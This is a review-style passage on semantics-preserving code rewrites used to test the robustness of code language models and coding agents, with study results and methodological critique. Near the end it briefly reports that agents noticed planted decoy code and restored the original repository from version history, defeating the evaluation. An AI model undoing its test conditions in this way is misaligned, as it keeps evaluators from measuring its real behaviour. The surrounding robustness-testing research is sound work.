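`Report` inherits from `Base`, so `Base` has to come first. `save` calls `load` to get a default value, and Python computes default values when it runs the definition, so `load` has to come before `save`. If `save` called `load` only in its body, the two could come in either order, because Python doesn't run the body until something calls `save`.

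SchrodingerRepo represents these requirements as a graph in which each definition is a node and an arrow connects two nodes when one needs the other at definition time. Besides default values and parent classes, the tool checks type annotations, decorators (functions that wrap another function as Python defines it) and expressions that run directly in a class body. It then uses randomized topological sorting to pick an order in which every definition comes after the ones it needs. Of the 24 possible orders for the four definitions above, six are valid. If the original order is the only valid one, the tool keeps it.

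The tool reorders only adjacent definitions. Any other statement between definitions, such as a line that sets a global variable, stays where it is, and nothing moves past it. The same rule applies to methods inside a class. If a file defines the same function name twice, the later definition replaces the earlier one, so the two have to stay in order even if neither uses the other. SchrodingerRepo also runs the repository's tests on the reordered version, which may catch cases like this.

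### Applying several rewrites in a row

If each rewrite in a chain preserves a program's behavior, the whole chain does too, however long it is, because equivalence is transitive. Mahmud and colleagues rely on this to build variants of whole repositories. For each variant, they draw three of their 14 transformations and apply them at many places. Guan and colleagues combine rewrites on single functions, for example switching the loop, unfolding constants and giving the variables random names.

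The argument holds only if the tool checks each guard on the program as it stands at that step. Suppose a program sets `x = 0` twice in a row. Deleting either line alone is safe, but a tool that approved both deletions in advance would remove the variable altogether.

Small risks also add up over long chains of rewrites. Suppose a rule breaks the program at one place in a thousand, and a variant applies it at 3,000 places. If the failures are independent, the variant has only about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of preserving the program's meaning. On a single short function, the same rule would almost never fail. This is why Mahmud and colleagues skip a place whenever they can't establish from the code that the guard holds.

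### Rewrites written by a language model

Writing rules by hand is slow and tends to produce the same few rewrites. A language model can help by writing the program that carries out a transformation or by rewriting each piece of code directly.

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, took the first route. They wanted to test clone detectors, models that judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent new transformations, then write 20 candidate programs for each one. To choose among the candidates, they ran each on 1,000 sample programs and computed a score:

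R(T) = (1/n) Σ A(x, T(x)) · L(x, T(x))

Here *x* is a sample program, *T(x)* is the rewritten version, and *n* is the number of samples. *A* is 1 if the rewritten version behaves the same on the unit tests and 0 if not. *L* is the distance between the two versions according to a clone detector, from 0 to 1. A candidate therefore scores on a program only if the tests still pass, and it scores higher if the clone detector rates the two versions as less similar. But a candidate that breaks 300 of the programs can still outscore one that breaks none if its other rewrites are drastic enough. Every output therefore has to be tested again later, and Hooda and colleagues discard versions that are no longer equivalent when they search for the strongest combinations.

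They also had the model write four standard transformations and compared them with ReCode's versions, counting how many of 1,000 programs each one changed without breaking the tests. For renaming variables, the count was 989 with ReCode's version and 760 with the model's. The counts were 680 and 458 for rewriting conditions, 241 and 218 for swapping branches, and 621 and 706 for switching loops. Hooda and colleagues call these roughly the same, but the model's counts are well below ReCode's for the first two. A low count can mean that a transformation rarely applies or that it often breaks something. Nearly every program has a variable to rename, so the gap of 229 for renaming probably includes many failures.

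The 20 newly invented transformations go well beyond the usual ones. One of them, "State Variable Accumulation with Bitwise Memory", worked on 840 programs, while another worked on only 11.

*Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (2026) reports less encouraging results for rules written by models. In a sample of 72 rules, half failed to produce the expected syntax tree, and only one of those 36 still preserved equivalence. The models tested included Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-oss-120B, which are far behind the best models of 2026, so newer models may do better.

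SchrodingerRepo takes the second route for one of its transformations. It finds the code most closely tied to a bug and has a model restate that code in a substantially different form without fixing the bug. With no pattern or guard to restrict it, the model can change a whole algorithm where a rule would only change a loop. But there is no general argument that the result is equivalent, so SchrodingerRepo relies on tests. It keeps a rewrite only if all the tests that passed before still pass and the tests for the bug still fail. The second condition is needed because a model asked to restate faulty code may also fix it, leaving the coding agent with nothing to do.

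## Renaming variables, functions and classes

A program runs the same whether a variable is named `total` or `var1`. The hard part of renaming is finding every use of a name without changing anything else that has the same spelling.

### How a safe rename works

Suppose a tool has to rename the dictionary `count` inside this function:

```python
count = 0

def tally(words):
    count = {}
    for w in words:
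        count[w] = count.get(w, 0) + 1
    return count

print(count, "files read")
```

The tool first finds the name's scope, the part of the program where the name refers to this variable. Because `tally` assigns to `count`, the name is local to the function, and the `count` on the first and last lines is a different variable that must keep its name. The tool then collects the four uses of the local variable. It doesn't rename `get` because that name belongs to Python's dictionary type.

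The new name must not match another name the function uses. Renaming the dictionary to `w` would merge it with the loop variable. The name `len` would work here, but if the function also contained `len(words)`, Python would try to call the dictionary and raise an error.

Finally, the tool changes all four uses together. If it missed the one in `return count`, that line would refer to the global variable, and the function would return 0 without an error.

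Computer scientists call consistent renaming alpha-renaming. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same, but Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* that comparing the syntax is enough to decide whether two programs differ only by a consistent renaming. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) check a rename by requiring the syntax trees before and after it to be identical apart from the renamed labels.

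### Where a rename breaks

A function's parameters are local variables, but code outside the function can use their names. If a program defines `area(width, height)` and calls `area(width=3, height=4)`, renaming `width` only inside the function makes the call fail. The Python proposal for positional-only parameters, whose names callers can't use, notes that library authors otherwise have to choose parameter names carefully, even when the names mean nothing to callers.

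Programs can also look names up as strings. The call `getattr(report, "total")` fetches the attribute `total`, but the syntax tree records `"total"` only as a string, so a tool that renames the attribute will miss it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that no tool can find all such uses in general. Renaming can also break something without causing an error. The test runner pytest looks for functions whose names start with `test`, so if a tool renames `test_login` to `func3`, that test no longer runs and the test suite still passes.

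Imported libraries also depend on certain names. To make Python's `json` library handle a new type of object, a programmer can write a class with a method called `default`, which the library calls for objects it can't convert. If the method has any other name, the library won't call it. Shen and colleagues therefore rename only what the code snippet defines. In a separate experiment, they also replaced names defined outside the snippet where the code uses them, by adding a line such as `var5 = loads` and then using `var5`. The models' accuracy at judging whether a description matched the code fell by another 2 to 4 percentage points compared with a control that had similar extra code.

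Hidden tests that still use the old name cause the most misleading failures. If the prompt asks for `func0` but the tests call `remove_lowercase`, every solution fails, however good the model is. This is easy to spot with a single function because the pass rate drops to zero. In a repository, perhaps only a few tests use the old name, so the smaller drop could be mistaken for a real loss of ability.

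### What a new name removes or adds

One HumanEval task is to compute the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the numbers in a list from their mean. The table shows the first line of a solution under different naming schemes. The original, placeholder and misleading versions come from Shen and colleagues. The random strings follow the style of Guan and colleagues, and the other two rows are made-up examples.

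| Names | First line of the solution | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `mean = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)` | Nothing |
| Placeholders | `var0 = sum(para0) / len(para0)` | Removes the meaning but still marks the parameter |
| Random strings | `Rjm = sum(QxL) / len(QxL)` | Removes the meaning and the marking |
| Synonyms | `average = sum(values) / len(values)` | Keeps the meaning in other words |
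| Predicted by a model | `total = sum(data) / len(data)` | Looks natural but may be less accurate |
| Misleading | `even_count = sum(num) / len(num)` | Removes the true cue and adds a false one |

Shen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo complete this function without its English description. The model succeeded with the original names and with placeholder names. When the function was named `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that returns the difference between the counts of even and odd numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, this code returns 0 instead of the correct answer, 1.0.

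Another of their experiments separates the effect of uninformative names from that of misleading ones more clearly. They took misleading names from an unrelated program, then asked models to choose between the correct description of the code and a description of the unrelated program. Three of the four models lost at most 0.4 points with placeholders but 20 to 25 points with misleading names. GPT-3.5-turbo lost more in both cases, falling from 92.8% to 81.4% with placeholders and to 52.4% with misleading names, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

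Natural-looking names don't necessarily hurt a model's performance less than placeholders do. In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) had small language models suggest names that fit the context, then changed one name per program. When they renamed a local variable, the success rates of five small bug-repair models fell by 50% to 57% in relative terms. Their example changes `temp`, which means almost nothing, to `count`, which suggests that the variable counts something.

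Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when models completed half-written HumanEval solutions. The similar names in this table are replacements close in meaning, chosen with the help of a language model:

| Model | Original | Similar names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9% | 61.4% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 52.3% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
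| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 83.1% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

The figures are pass@1. All four models did better with placeholders than with similar names, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 even beat its original score. Shen and colleagues suspect that a similar name can introduce its own associations, whereas a placeholder is neutral. They didn't test this explanation, and all four models date from 2024.

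Placeholders can still cause failures. Guan and colleagues give an example from CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions whose output the model has to predict:

```python
def f(lists):
    lists[1].clear()
    lists[2] += lists[1]
    return lists[0]
```

The input is a list of three lists, and the function returns the first of them, `[395, 666, 7, 4]`. GPT-4o mini got this right, but after Guan and colleagues renamed `lists` to `var1`, it answered 395 instead of the list. They suggest that the name `lists` had helped, and that `var1[0]` usually stands for a number in the code that models learn from. DeepSeek V3 gave the right answer both times. Such failures were fairly rare. With placeholder names, seven of the ten models lost only 1 to 2 points across CRUXEval. The other three, all from the older StarCoder2 family, lost between 5 and 21 points.

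### Renaming a whole repository

In a repository, the problems with keyword arguments, strings and hidden tests can all occur at once. SchrodingerRepo, by Chen and colleagues, avoids most of them by changing only the names that the coding agent sees and leaving those in the files unchanged.

The tool collects the names that the repository itself defines, excluding Python keywords, built-in functions and names from other libraries. It then splits each name into words and assigns each word a replacement. In the web framework Django, for example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite` because "Query" maps to "Ledger" and "Set" to "Suite". Any other name that contains "Query" also gets "Ledger". The tool keeps naming conventions, such as capitals for constants, and renames folders too, so `django/db/models/fields` becomes `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/entries`.

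A translator sits between the agent and the real repository. If the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the translator searches for `QuerySet` and puts the new names into the results. It also puts the new names into the issue text and error messages. Within a command, it changes only names and code, and it translates back only replacements that have already come up in the session. At the end, the tool compares the edited files with the originals to get the patch. The tests therefore run on code with the original names, so no test can fail just because it uses one of them.

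Mapping individual words instead of whole names preserves the connections between names. An agent can still guess that two classes with "Ledger" in their names belong together, which it couldn't do with `class17` and `class42`. But "Ledger" also suggests accounting, and this code handles database queries. A lower score could therefore come from losing the familiar names or from the mildly misleading new ones. Renaming alone reduced the pass rate by 6.0 to 7.4 points for the three models on which Chen and colleagues tested it, more than any of their other single rewrites.

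### Describing code and predicting its output

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing names hurts some tasks more than others. They began with a Python class that implements Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game from the original code, but without the names it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game.

They then compared two benchmarks. ClassEval contains Python classes with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-contest problems, where most names are as short as `n`. The median variable name has about 8 characters in ClassEval and 2 in LiveCodeBench. Four models described the programs, and GPT-4o graded each description against a reference, on a scale that Le and colleagues converted to run from 0 to 100:

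| Model | ClassEval, original | ClassEval, renamed | LiveCodeBench, original | LiveCodeBench, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

The ClassEval figures are for descriptions of whole classes, which lost 11 to 29 points. Descriptions of single methods lost 4 to 21 points. No model lost more than 6 points on contest code. GPT-4o also graded its own descriptions, which might have inflated its scores but doesn't easily explain why they fell the most.

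Predicting a program's output shouldn't depend on names at all. For this task Le and colleagues kept only the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and told the models to work through each one step by step. They tried four naming schemes: placeholders such as `var1`, strings of lookalike characters, terms from an unrelated field such as `adrenaline_fd`, and misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up. The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over five runs:

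| Model | Original | Placeholders | Lookalikes | Unrelated terms | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClassEval** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
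| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Nearly every score fell, but the ClassEval results cover only 37 programs. Each program is therefore worth 2.7 points, and the smaller differences may reflect only one or two programs.

Lookalike names lowered scores the most, by an average of 9 points on ClassEval and 14 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 4 and 7 for placeholders. Neither kind of name has any meaning, so the difference must have another cause, probably that the models had trouble telling the lookalike variables apart, as a person would. Misleading names lowered scores by only 3 to 4 points on average, much less than in Shen and colleagues' experiments. That may be because the models had to trace the code step by step, which made them less likely to guess from a name.

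The losses on LiveCodeBench are surprising because contest code has few meaningful names. Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names help a model recall memorised answers. To test this, they gave the programs new inputs with different correct outputs, then counted how often a model still gave the *old* output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with lookalikes and twice with misleading names. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3. This is decent evidence that names can trigger memorised answers in these two models. But DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, and its score there still fell by 7.5 points with lookalike names, so memorised outputs can't fully explain the losses.

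### Swapped built-in functions

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried an extreme kind of misleading name in 2023. Python lets a program reassign its built-in functions, so they started each prompt with a line that swaps two of them:

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

If a Python program first swaps the names `len` and `print`, the correct way to print the length of `x` is `len(print(x))`, although `print(len(x))` is far more common in ordinary code. One study tested models on 1,000 such problems, built from functions on GitHub, by measuring which of the two versions each model assigned a higher probability. Every model assigned the higher probability to the wrong version every time, and in the OPT and GPT-3 families the gap tended to be wider for larger models. Chat models, which were asked to choose the correct version, did little better.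 Anthropic's Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 less than 4%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded in 2023 that larger models alone would not solve the problem. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) repeated the test with newer models in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*. Answering directly, GPT-4o mini got 1.65% right and GPT-4.1 nano got 2.8%. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length before it answers, was tested on a tenth of the problems and got 94% right. The failure seen in 2023 was therefore not a permanent limit of language models.

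### Whether relying on names is a fault

Miceli-Barone and colleagues see their result as a case of *shortcut learning*, where a model relies on word patterns that usually go with the right answer instead of working out what the code does. This criticism seems right when the model is asked what a program outputs, because a consistent rename can't change the output and so shouldn't change the answer.

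Names matter more when the question is what a program is for. A function that multiplies a price by 1.2 could be adding a tax or a tip, and often a reader can tell which only from the name. Names can even determine whether code is wrong. If `add_tax` lowers the price, it has a bug, but the same code might be correct under the name `apply_discount`. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) note in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* that people rely on names for this too, and that misleading names can give them false confidence. So when GPT-4o fails to recognise Minesweeper without the names, its lower score is only partly a sign of poor understanding, because it has also lost evidence of what the program is for.

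Shen and colleagues object to models giving names too much weight when the code contradicts them, not to models using names at all. To test whether models always do this, they had three models infer the types of 317 variables, each of which could be determined from the nearby code. Replacing the original names with placeholders or misleading names changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. At least on this easy task, the models didn't follow misleading names when the code made the answer clear.

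Training a model to ignore names can also make it worse at summarizing ordinary code. When Shen and colleagues trained the small model CodeT5 only on code with placeholders for names, its text-overlap score for summaries of misleadingly named code rose from 11.7 to 15.0, but its score for ordinary code fell from 22.6 to 20.9.

A model can also keep a false name after working out what the code does. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on two JavaScript programs with misleading names. The model corrected the names when the code was readable. But in all 12 runs of an experiment where it had to restore a deliberately scrambled physics program, it kept the name `attraction` for a repulsive force, even when the prompt told it to check the names. In most runs on this program, its comments described the operations correctly. When asked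 to write a fresh implementation instead, it kept the false names in only 20% of runs. Perhaps the model reasonably took restoring the program to include restoring its names.

When a model writes code from a prompt, the function's name is part of the request, so replacing it with a placeholder is a fair test only if the description still states the whole task. A misleading name contradicts the description or, if there is no description, changes the task. This weakens Shen and colleagues' `even_odd_count` example, because they had removed the English description and the name was the main statement of what the function should do. The half-written line computed a mean, which was a sign that the name might be wrong, but a programmer could also have trusted the name and decided that the line was a mistake.

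## Checking that a rewritten program still does the same thing

Guards should keep a program's behavior unchanged, but a rewriting tool can have bugs. If a rewrite breaks the program and a model fails on the variant, the drop in its score reflects a fault in the experiment rather than a weakness in the model.

### What counts as the same behavior

Equivalent programs must produce the same results, errors and external side effects on every input. Mahmud and colleagues add that if one halts, the other must too. A variant can be slower than the original and still be equivalent, though it could then fail a test that has a time limit.

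No general procedure can decide whether two programs meet this definition. To see why, take any program `P` and compare these two functions:

```python
def f():
    return 0

def g():
    run_in_isolation(P)    # discard P's output, errors and effects
    return 0
```

If `P` eventually stops, `g` returns 0, just like `f`. If `P` runs forever, `g` never returns. A tool that could always tell whether `f` and `g` are equivalent could therefore tell whether any program `P` stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

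No tool can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs, but one can still prove that a particular pair is equivalent. A rewrite rule with a complete guard amounts to such a proof, and it covers every place where the guard holds. However, people write guards by hand and overlook cases.

In practice, Mahmud and colleagues count a transformation as semantics-preserving if every test in a project's test suite has the same outcome before and after it, so a test that failed on the original program should also fail on the rewritten one. Running two versions of a program on the same tests and comparing the results is called differential testing.

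### Published rewrites that changed behavior

The best evidence that faulty rewrites are common comes from *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025), a study that aimed to improve models that look for security flaws in C and C++ functions. The researchers planned to show a model several variants of a function and combine its answers, for example by majority vote. They needed many transformations for this, so they searched the literature and found 94 in 28 publications.

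Nineteen of the publications shared their code. Hort and colleagues chose the four, including NatGen, that offered several transformations for C or C++, which gave them 39 in total. They applied each transformation to functions from Devign, a dataset of 27,318 functions from open-source projects, and read up to 20 of the results. They rejected a transformation if it had changed the behavior of even one function they read. This ruled out 23 of the 39, including all of those from NatGen.

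One of the faulty transformations moves the declaration of a variable into the loop that uses it:

```c
// before
unsigned i;
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) foo();
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) bar();

// after
for (unsigned i = 0; i < 10; i++) foo();
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) bar();
```

In the rewritten version, `i` exists only inside the first loop, so the second loop uses an undeclared variable. A compiler would normally reject this, but a model that labels functions takes only their text as input, so a researcher could run the whole experiment without noticing the error.

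Another fault was that the renaming tool from the RoPGen project didn't account for the assembly code in some Devign functions. Presumably, it could rename a variable in the C code but not in the assembly.

Hort and colleagues think some of these edge cases never came up in the original studies' datasets. Some of the tools were also built for a different purpose, such as disguising who wrote a program, and for whole files rather than single functions. The original experiments may therefore have had fewer broken variants than this check suggests.

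The 59% is the share of transformations that produced at least one wrong program in a sample of 20, not the share of rewritten programs that were wrong. A sample of 20 also easily misses rare faults. A transformation that breaks one function in a hundred would pass this check 82% of the time, so some of the 16 transformations that passed may be faulty too.

Rewrites that change what a program does have probably made models look more fragile in earlier robustness figures than they are. If a rewrite introduces a real bug, a bug detector may be right to change its answer, but the study counts the change against it. If a rewrite breaks the first half of a solution that a model has to complete, the finished program may fail its tests whatever the model adds. Nobody can correct the earlier figures without knowing how many of the rewritten programs were broken.

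Broken rewrites can't fully explain the changed predictions. The 16 transformations that passed the check still changed the predictions of the two models in the study, VulBERTa and PLBART, 49% of the time. Both models were weak, with accuracies of 64.7% and 61.8%, compared with about 54% for always answering "not vulnerable". Combining their answers on variants didn't improve accuracy, since no combination that used variants scored above 60.6%.

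ReCode, by Wang and colleagues, applies three of NatGen's rewrites to Python. The failures in C and C++ don't necessarily carry over to Python, but ReCode's results for these three rewrites deserve more caution than its results for rewrites such as adding blank lines.

### What a passing test suite can show

Mahmud and colleagues checked their 14 transformations on three Python projects with large test suites: SymPy, for symbolic mathematics (12,994 tests); sqlfluff, which checks the style of database queries (10,060); and xarray, for labelled arrays (19,917). For each transformation, they rewrote every place in the project where it could apply, ran the full test suite, and compared each test's outcome with its outcome on the original code. No outcome changed in about 600,000 comparisons. Rewriting every possible place is much more likely to reveal a rare fault than reading 20 examples.

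Mahmud and colleagues applied one transformation at a time so that if a test result changed, they would know which transformation was responsible. But the agents worked on variants that combined three transformations, and the researchers didn't rerun the tests on each variant before using it. They relied on the argument that a chain of semantics-preserving steps also preserves semantics.

The argument is sound, but the tests support only part of it. Suppose a tool rewrites program A into B with one rule, then B into C with another. The validation tested both rules on programs like A, which people wrote, but it didn't test the second rule on programs like B, which contain code that the first rule produced. For example, the rewrite for `for` loops produces `while True` loops that fetch each item inside a `try` block, and another rule can then unroll those loops. Programmers rarely write loops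 like that, so the validation may never have tested the unrolling rule on one. This combination is safe, but there are many others.

The three validation projects also cover only some of the code in the experiment, which included tasks from matplotlib, scikit-learn and Ansible. A rule could have a flaw that shows up only in code the validation projects don't cover. Testing every variant first would have meant 1,080 extra test runs for each pairing of a model with a scaffold, which seems feasible given that the experiment already included an agent run on every variant. Even a few broken variants could matter, because the largest average drop in the study was 6.7 percentage points. If 2% of the variants were impossible to solve, the resolve rate could fall by up to 2 points for that reason alone.

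Chen and colleagues test each SchrodingerRepo variant that has reordered definitions or model-written code, checking that the tests that passed before still pass and that the target bug's tests still fail. They use only the tests attached to a single SWE-bench task, often just a few dozen, whereas Mahmud and colleagues ran more than 10,000 per project. Human reviewers also looked at 100 random examples of each kind of transformation and confirmed that all still posed the same task. Finding no faults in 100 examples is good evidence, but the fault rate could still be as high as about 3%.

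Requiring that the bug's tests still fail doesn't ensure that a rewrite preserves the bug, because a test can fail for more than one reason. For example, if a function returns the wrong date and the rewrite makes it crash instead, the test fails both times, but the agent now has a different bug to fix. A rewrite can also break code that the test doesn't reach until the original bug is fixed, so an agent could write the right patch and still fail. If the rewrites follow fixed rules, one could look for such cases by applying them to the repaired repository and checking that all the tests pass.

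A rewritten program can pass all its tests and still behave differently from the original. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, without trying to preserve the programs' behaviour. Together the programs had more than 150,000 lines of code and 23,151 tests. On average, 36.8% of the edits left a program that still passed all its tests, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. Test suites that covered more of the code were only slightly better at catching the edits. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) confirmed the pattern in Java with a different tool.

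Some of these edits were harmless. For example, if a sorting program handles the left part of a list before the right part, swapping the two steps doesn't change the sorted list. But other edits changed the program's behavior in ways that its tests didn't detect. Schulte and colleagues showed this by planting bugs in 11 programs and holding back the tests that would reveal them. They generated 5,000 edited versions that passed the remaining tests. In eight of the programs, at least one edited version also passed the held-back test, so a random edit had fixed the bug without causing any other test to fail.

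How much a passing test suite means depends on how the rewrite was produced. Mahmud and colleagues use rules with guards, which already give a reason to expect equivalence, and the tests are a check for mistakes in those rules. SchrodingerRepo uses rewrites written by a model, without guards, so most of the evidence for equivalence has to come from the tests.

### Checking that new wording means the same

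Studies that reword the problem have to rely on people's judgment. Wang and colleagues asked software engineers with Python experience to compare 150 pairs of original and rewritten prompts from ReCode. Five people rated each pair 1 if the meaning was exactly the same, 0.5 if it had changed slightly, and 0 if completely. For 90% of the pairs, at least three people chose 1. The average score was 0.92.

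One of ReCode's examples shows how rewording a prompt can go wrong. The original task is to find all words in a string that are at least four characters long. Automatic synonym replacement turned this into finding words which "equal at least 4 character long in a chain". "Chain" is a synonym of "string" in ordinary English but not in programming. The new prompt no longer states the task properly, though a good programmer might guess what it means.

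A 10% error rate matters more in ReCode than in a study that averages over variants, because ReCode gives credit for a task only if the model solves all its variants. If each variant independently had a 10% chance of changing the meaning, a set of five would include at least one bad variant 41% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, since bad rewordings tend to come from particular methods, and models can often work out what a garbled sentence meant.

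Wang and colleagues also tried an automatic check, which turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. The average similarity was 0.93 for descriptions and 0.81 for function names. But capitalizing a few letters of `intersperse` gave a similarity of only 0.21, although no person would think the meaning had changed. Wang and colleagues consider the human ratings more reliable.

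Language models produce better rewordings than synonym lists do. In *SPARK*, Taherkhani, Hemmati and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o reword programming problems in 14 ways to get more varied solutions from other models. Three of the researchers checked a random sample of 500 of the 12,586 rewordings and judged that 96.4% kept the meaning, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. They agreed on 88.9% of the judgments.

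The clear exception was turning instructions into questions, which kept the meaning only 79.6% of the time (margin of 9.9 points). "Is it possible to generate a function called X?" is still recognisable as a request, but if GPT-4o also turns the detailed requirements into questions, they become optional for the model writing the code.

The ratings depend a lot on what counts as meaning. Taherkhani and colleagues gave a perfect score to rewordings that replaced the function's name with a deliberately misleading one, even though such a name contradicts the description. They also report a margin of error of zero for the perfect scores, which is too optimistic. For rewordings that removed the function's name, the other margins imply a sample of only about 30, and finding no faults among 30 is compatible with a true fault rate of nearly 10%.

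In SchrodingerRepo, one model rewrites the issue, a second looks for requirements lost in the rewrite and has them restored, and an engineer reviews the result before the agent sees it.

### Whether a rewrite has to look natural

A rewrite can preserve a program's behavior perfectly and still produce code that nobody would write. Researchers disagree about whether this matters.

Wang and colleagues think rewritten prompts should look natural. They want to know how a model will cope with the prompts that users actually write, and failures on bizarre code are weak evidence of that. They left out adversarial attacks, which search for the change that does the most damage, because it is hard to keep such changes natural. To measure how natural their prompts were, they had five annotators rate 300 original and rewritten prompts as natural (1), possible but rare (0.5) or not natural (0). The originals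 averaged 0.92, while the rewritten prompts averaged 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP. Most of the difference came from typing errors and random capitals.

Guan and colleagues reject naturalness as a criterion. They object that it has no accepted measure, and that the usual automatic method, scoring code by the probability a language model assigns to it, favors code like that model's training data. This bias is a particular problem for them because they rewrite benchmarks to get away from code that models may have memorized. They also point out that some benchmarks are already artificial. For instance, a language model wrote the functions in CRUXEval. They think a benchmark should test whether a model understands what code does, and that a model that understands a loop should still understand it when it is rewritten in an ugly way.

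In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) interviewed four senior developers, three of whom were unsure what "natural" meant when applied to a code change. They used the interviews to write concrete criteria, then had ten developers judge about 1,100 rewrites of real Java bugs. The developers called 58.8% of the rewrites natural and 19.3% unnatural, with strong agreement. So people can judge naturalness fairly consistently, but only when given concrete criteria. ReCode's annotators, who had only brief definitions, agreed much less about naturalness than about meaning.

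Including unnatural rewrites also affects the results. Of the rewrites that changed the outcome of a bug-repair model, only 52.4% were natural. Le-Cong and colleagues conclude that unnatural rewrites distort robustness tests and could lead researchers to fix problems that hardly ever occur. This seems a bit strong, because natural rewrites made up 58.8% of the total. If the models saw all the rewrites, a natural one was still about three-quarters as likely to change the outcome as an unnatural one. The models would look better if the tests left out unnatural rewrites, but they still wouldn't look robust.

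An automatic measure would make it easier to judge whether a rewrite looks natural. Le-Cong and colleagues compared how predictable the code was to a language model before and after the rewrite, which avoids penalizing a rewrite for oddness already in the original. Given one natural and one unnatural rewrite, their measure ranks them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes it useful for sorting large numbers of variants but too unreliable to replace human judges.

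The two sides are partly asking different questions. Predicting how often a model will fail its users requires variants that resemble what users write, but a test of whether the model can follow a program's logic can fairly use strange code, as long as it is equivalent to the original. Mahmud and colleagues use both kinds of rewrite, including decoys, which are dead code containing words from the issue. An agent finds this code when it searches for those words.

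Unnatural code can also invalidate tests of coding agents. When a repository contained too many decoys, agents often noticed the tampering and restored the original code from the version history, so the run no longer measured the effect of the rewrite. Mahmud and colleagues had to limit how many files could contain decoys so that the agents would treat the code as ordinary.

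## Choosing variants and measuring the fall in pass rate

Even a short function has more equivalent variants than anyone could test, since a single variable can take almost any new name. Researchers have to pick only some of them, and both that choice and the way they combine the results affect how fragile a model looks.

### Fixed, random and guided choices

The simplest method is to apply the same rewrite to every task. This takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and means that a fall in the score can be traced to one change. But the result covers only that rewrite. For example, a model that copes when a variable is renamed `var1` may still fail when the new name is `x7q`.

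Random sampling tests a wider range of variants. For each type of rewrite, Wang and colleagues generate five random versions of every ReCode prompt. Mahmud and colleagues generate 20 random variants of each repository, each using three transformations. For each transformation, their tool picks a random probability between 0 and 1, selects each file with that probability, and rewrites 70% of the suitable places in the selected files. Some variants therefore change only a few files, while others change almost all of them.

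The average result over random variants estimates typical harm, but only for the kind of variant the tool produces. Mahmud and colleagues always include the files that the gold patch edits, so their variants probably disturb the relevant code more often than ordinary refactoring would.

A guided search uses the model's answers to choose what to try next. Asgari and colleagues' review describes a genetic algorithm that looks for the sequence of transformations that lowers a model's score the most. Another method tries random variable names and is more likely to keep those that reduce the model's confidence more. Unguided methods were still the most common in the papers they reviewed. Guided search seems to find more failures, at least on ordinary text. In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025), search algorithms clearly beat random search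 at finding text changes that caused many failures with few tokens.

The worst variant is at least as harmful as the average one, so the average harm from random variants is a lower bound on the harm a thorough search could find. Mahmud and colleagues chose random sampling partly for this reason. However, the worst variant may be far more harmful than this bound suggests. A search can also overstate the harm in everyday use, since users may hardly ever encounter a single harmful variant found among thousands.

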